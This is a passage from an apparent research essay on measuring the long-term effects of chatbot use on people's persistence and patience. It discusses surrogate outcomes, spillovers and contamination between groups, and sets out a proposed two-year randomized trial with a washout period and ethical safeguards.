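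Netflix predicted the value of the same measure seven weeks later. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term outcome than an early measurement of that outcome, so a chatbot trial should use persistence at three months, rather than satisfaction, to predict persistence at two years. Even this would fail if the effect began only after the three-month measurement. Researchers at Pandora compared several non-experimental methods with a 21-month experiment and found that the methods' estimates were often biased and sometimes in the wrong direction.

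Another difficulty is that people keep using the chatbot after the early measurements. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by predicting one interval at a time and using each prediction to make the next. Suppose each quarter of use lowers a disposition score by 0.05, and 80% of the earlier loss carries over from one quarter to the next. The predicted loss after two years is then 0.21. If all of the earlier loss carries over, the predicted loss is 0.40. A short trial can't measure the carry-over precisely enough to choose between these predictions, or show whether it is the same in the eighth quarter as in the second.

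Researchers can check an index only against long experiments, and an index that works for one kind of change may mislead them about another. No chatbot trial has yet followed dispositions for a year, so researchers cannot yet check an index for persistence or patience. Sigerson and colleagues conclude there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

### What trials of individuals leave out

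Even a long trial measures only the difference between people with and without a chatbot in the same society. Suppose chatbots lead clients everywhere to expect a reply within the hour. Everyone who deals with clients becomes less patient by 0.3 standard deviations, and those who use a chatbot themselves become less patient by a further 0.1. The trial would correctly measure the effect of 0.1 but miss the larger decline of 0.3, because it occurs in both groups.

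Norms about using chatbots may change quickly. After five days of discussing relationships with a chatbot, Akbulut and colleagues' participants found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so answering the surveys may have caused some of the change. But if chatbot use does change people's views and they talk to their friends about it, the views of a control group made up of those friends will change too.

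Researchers can measure shared effects by assigning whole firms, schools or towns to each group. This takes many more people, because colleagues resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in persistence lies between firms and each firm contributes 50 people, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many people. Instead of 800 people per group, it needs about 2,760, in 55 firms. Such a trial would still miss norms that spread across a whole country.

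People who don't use chatbots are also becoming harder to find. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI daily. If 40% of a control group take up a chatbot during a trial and 10% of the treatment group never use theirs, the measured difference between the groups is half the true effect, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

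Deactivation trials are harder to interpret in children. An adult who stops using a chatbot can return to an old habit of working things out, but a child who has always had one may never have formed that habit. If a trial found no recovery after a month, it would not show whether the child could no longer develop the habit or only needed to be taught it. Researchers could test this by giving children with and without early access the same lessons in working unaided and checking whether the gap between the groups closes. Traits are also less stable in childhood and adolescence than later, so results from adults may understate the effects on children.

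Finally, companies will replace the chatbot several times before a two-year study ends. A trial that allows updates measures the effect of a sequence of chatbots. This is closer to what users experience, but the results are hard to apply to the next version.

### A feasible two-year trial

Researchers could recruit about 2,800 adults who rarely use chatbots and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group of 1,145 would get a paid subscription to a leading assistant immediately. The second group of about 500 would get it after a year. The third group of 1,145 would get it after the final tests at month 27, and would receive something of equal value in the meantime, such as a gym membership or newspaper subscription.

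| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −3 and 0 | Everyone takes the tests twice, and the first group then gets access |
| 3 | First follow-up |
| 12 | Second follow-up, after which the middle group gets access |
| 24 | Third follow-up, after which a random half of the first group stops using AI |
| 27 | Final tests, after which the last group gets access |

The middle group helps to separate the effect of length of use from the effect of the chatbot's version. At month 24 its members have used a chatbot for a year, as the first group had at month 12, but they started on a newer model. If the first group had lost 0.10 by month 12 and the middle group has lost 0.25 by month 24, the newer models are probably doing more harm.

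The tests have to stay comparable for two years, even as chatbots' abilities change. Participants would take them in a supervised room without phones, with new items of equal difficulty each time. To measure persistence, researchers would pay participants for solving a puzzle from a field unrelated to their work. Participants would also fill in a questionnaire about whether they see a change in themselves. At months 0, 12 and 24, each participant would be rated by two people who know them. At least one rater should come from outside work, and neither should be told which group the participant is in. Software would record AI use in all three groups, because some people will start using AI early and others will lose interest.

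The three months without AI are a washout, a break that lets temporary effects wear off. If 30% of the first group have dropped out, about 400 people stop using AI and 400 carry on. With a correlation of 0.80 between scores three months apart, the trial could detect a recovery of about 0.12. It could therefore show whether people had recovered from a loss of 0.20, but it might well miss a recovery from a loss of 0.10.

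The washout also faces the strictest ethical limits. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of South Korean workers who relied heavily on language models, researchers warned participants that going without could be stressful and let them leave at any time. Three months without AI is a much greater demand. Researchers should exclude people who need AI because of a disability or who turn to it in a crisis, and ask employers to agree in advance not to penalise slower work. Participants must be free to resume using AI without losing their payment for the tests. Some will resume, which makes the result less precise, but researchers can keep testing them and analyse them in the group they were assigned to.

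Researchers also cannot forbid the last group to use a tool that their colleagues have. They can ask for low use, pay a modest amount for it, and record what happens. An independent committee should see the results at month 12 and be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. It would be much harder to justify assigning heavy companion use to lonely people, or keeping a school's only study aid from half its pupils for two years. For those groups, researchers will probably have to rely on staggered roll-outs that someone else has already decided on.
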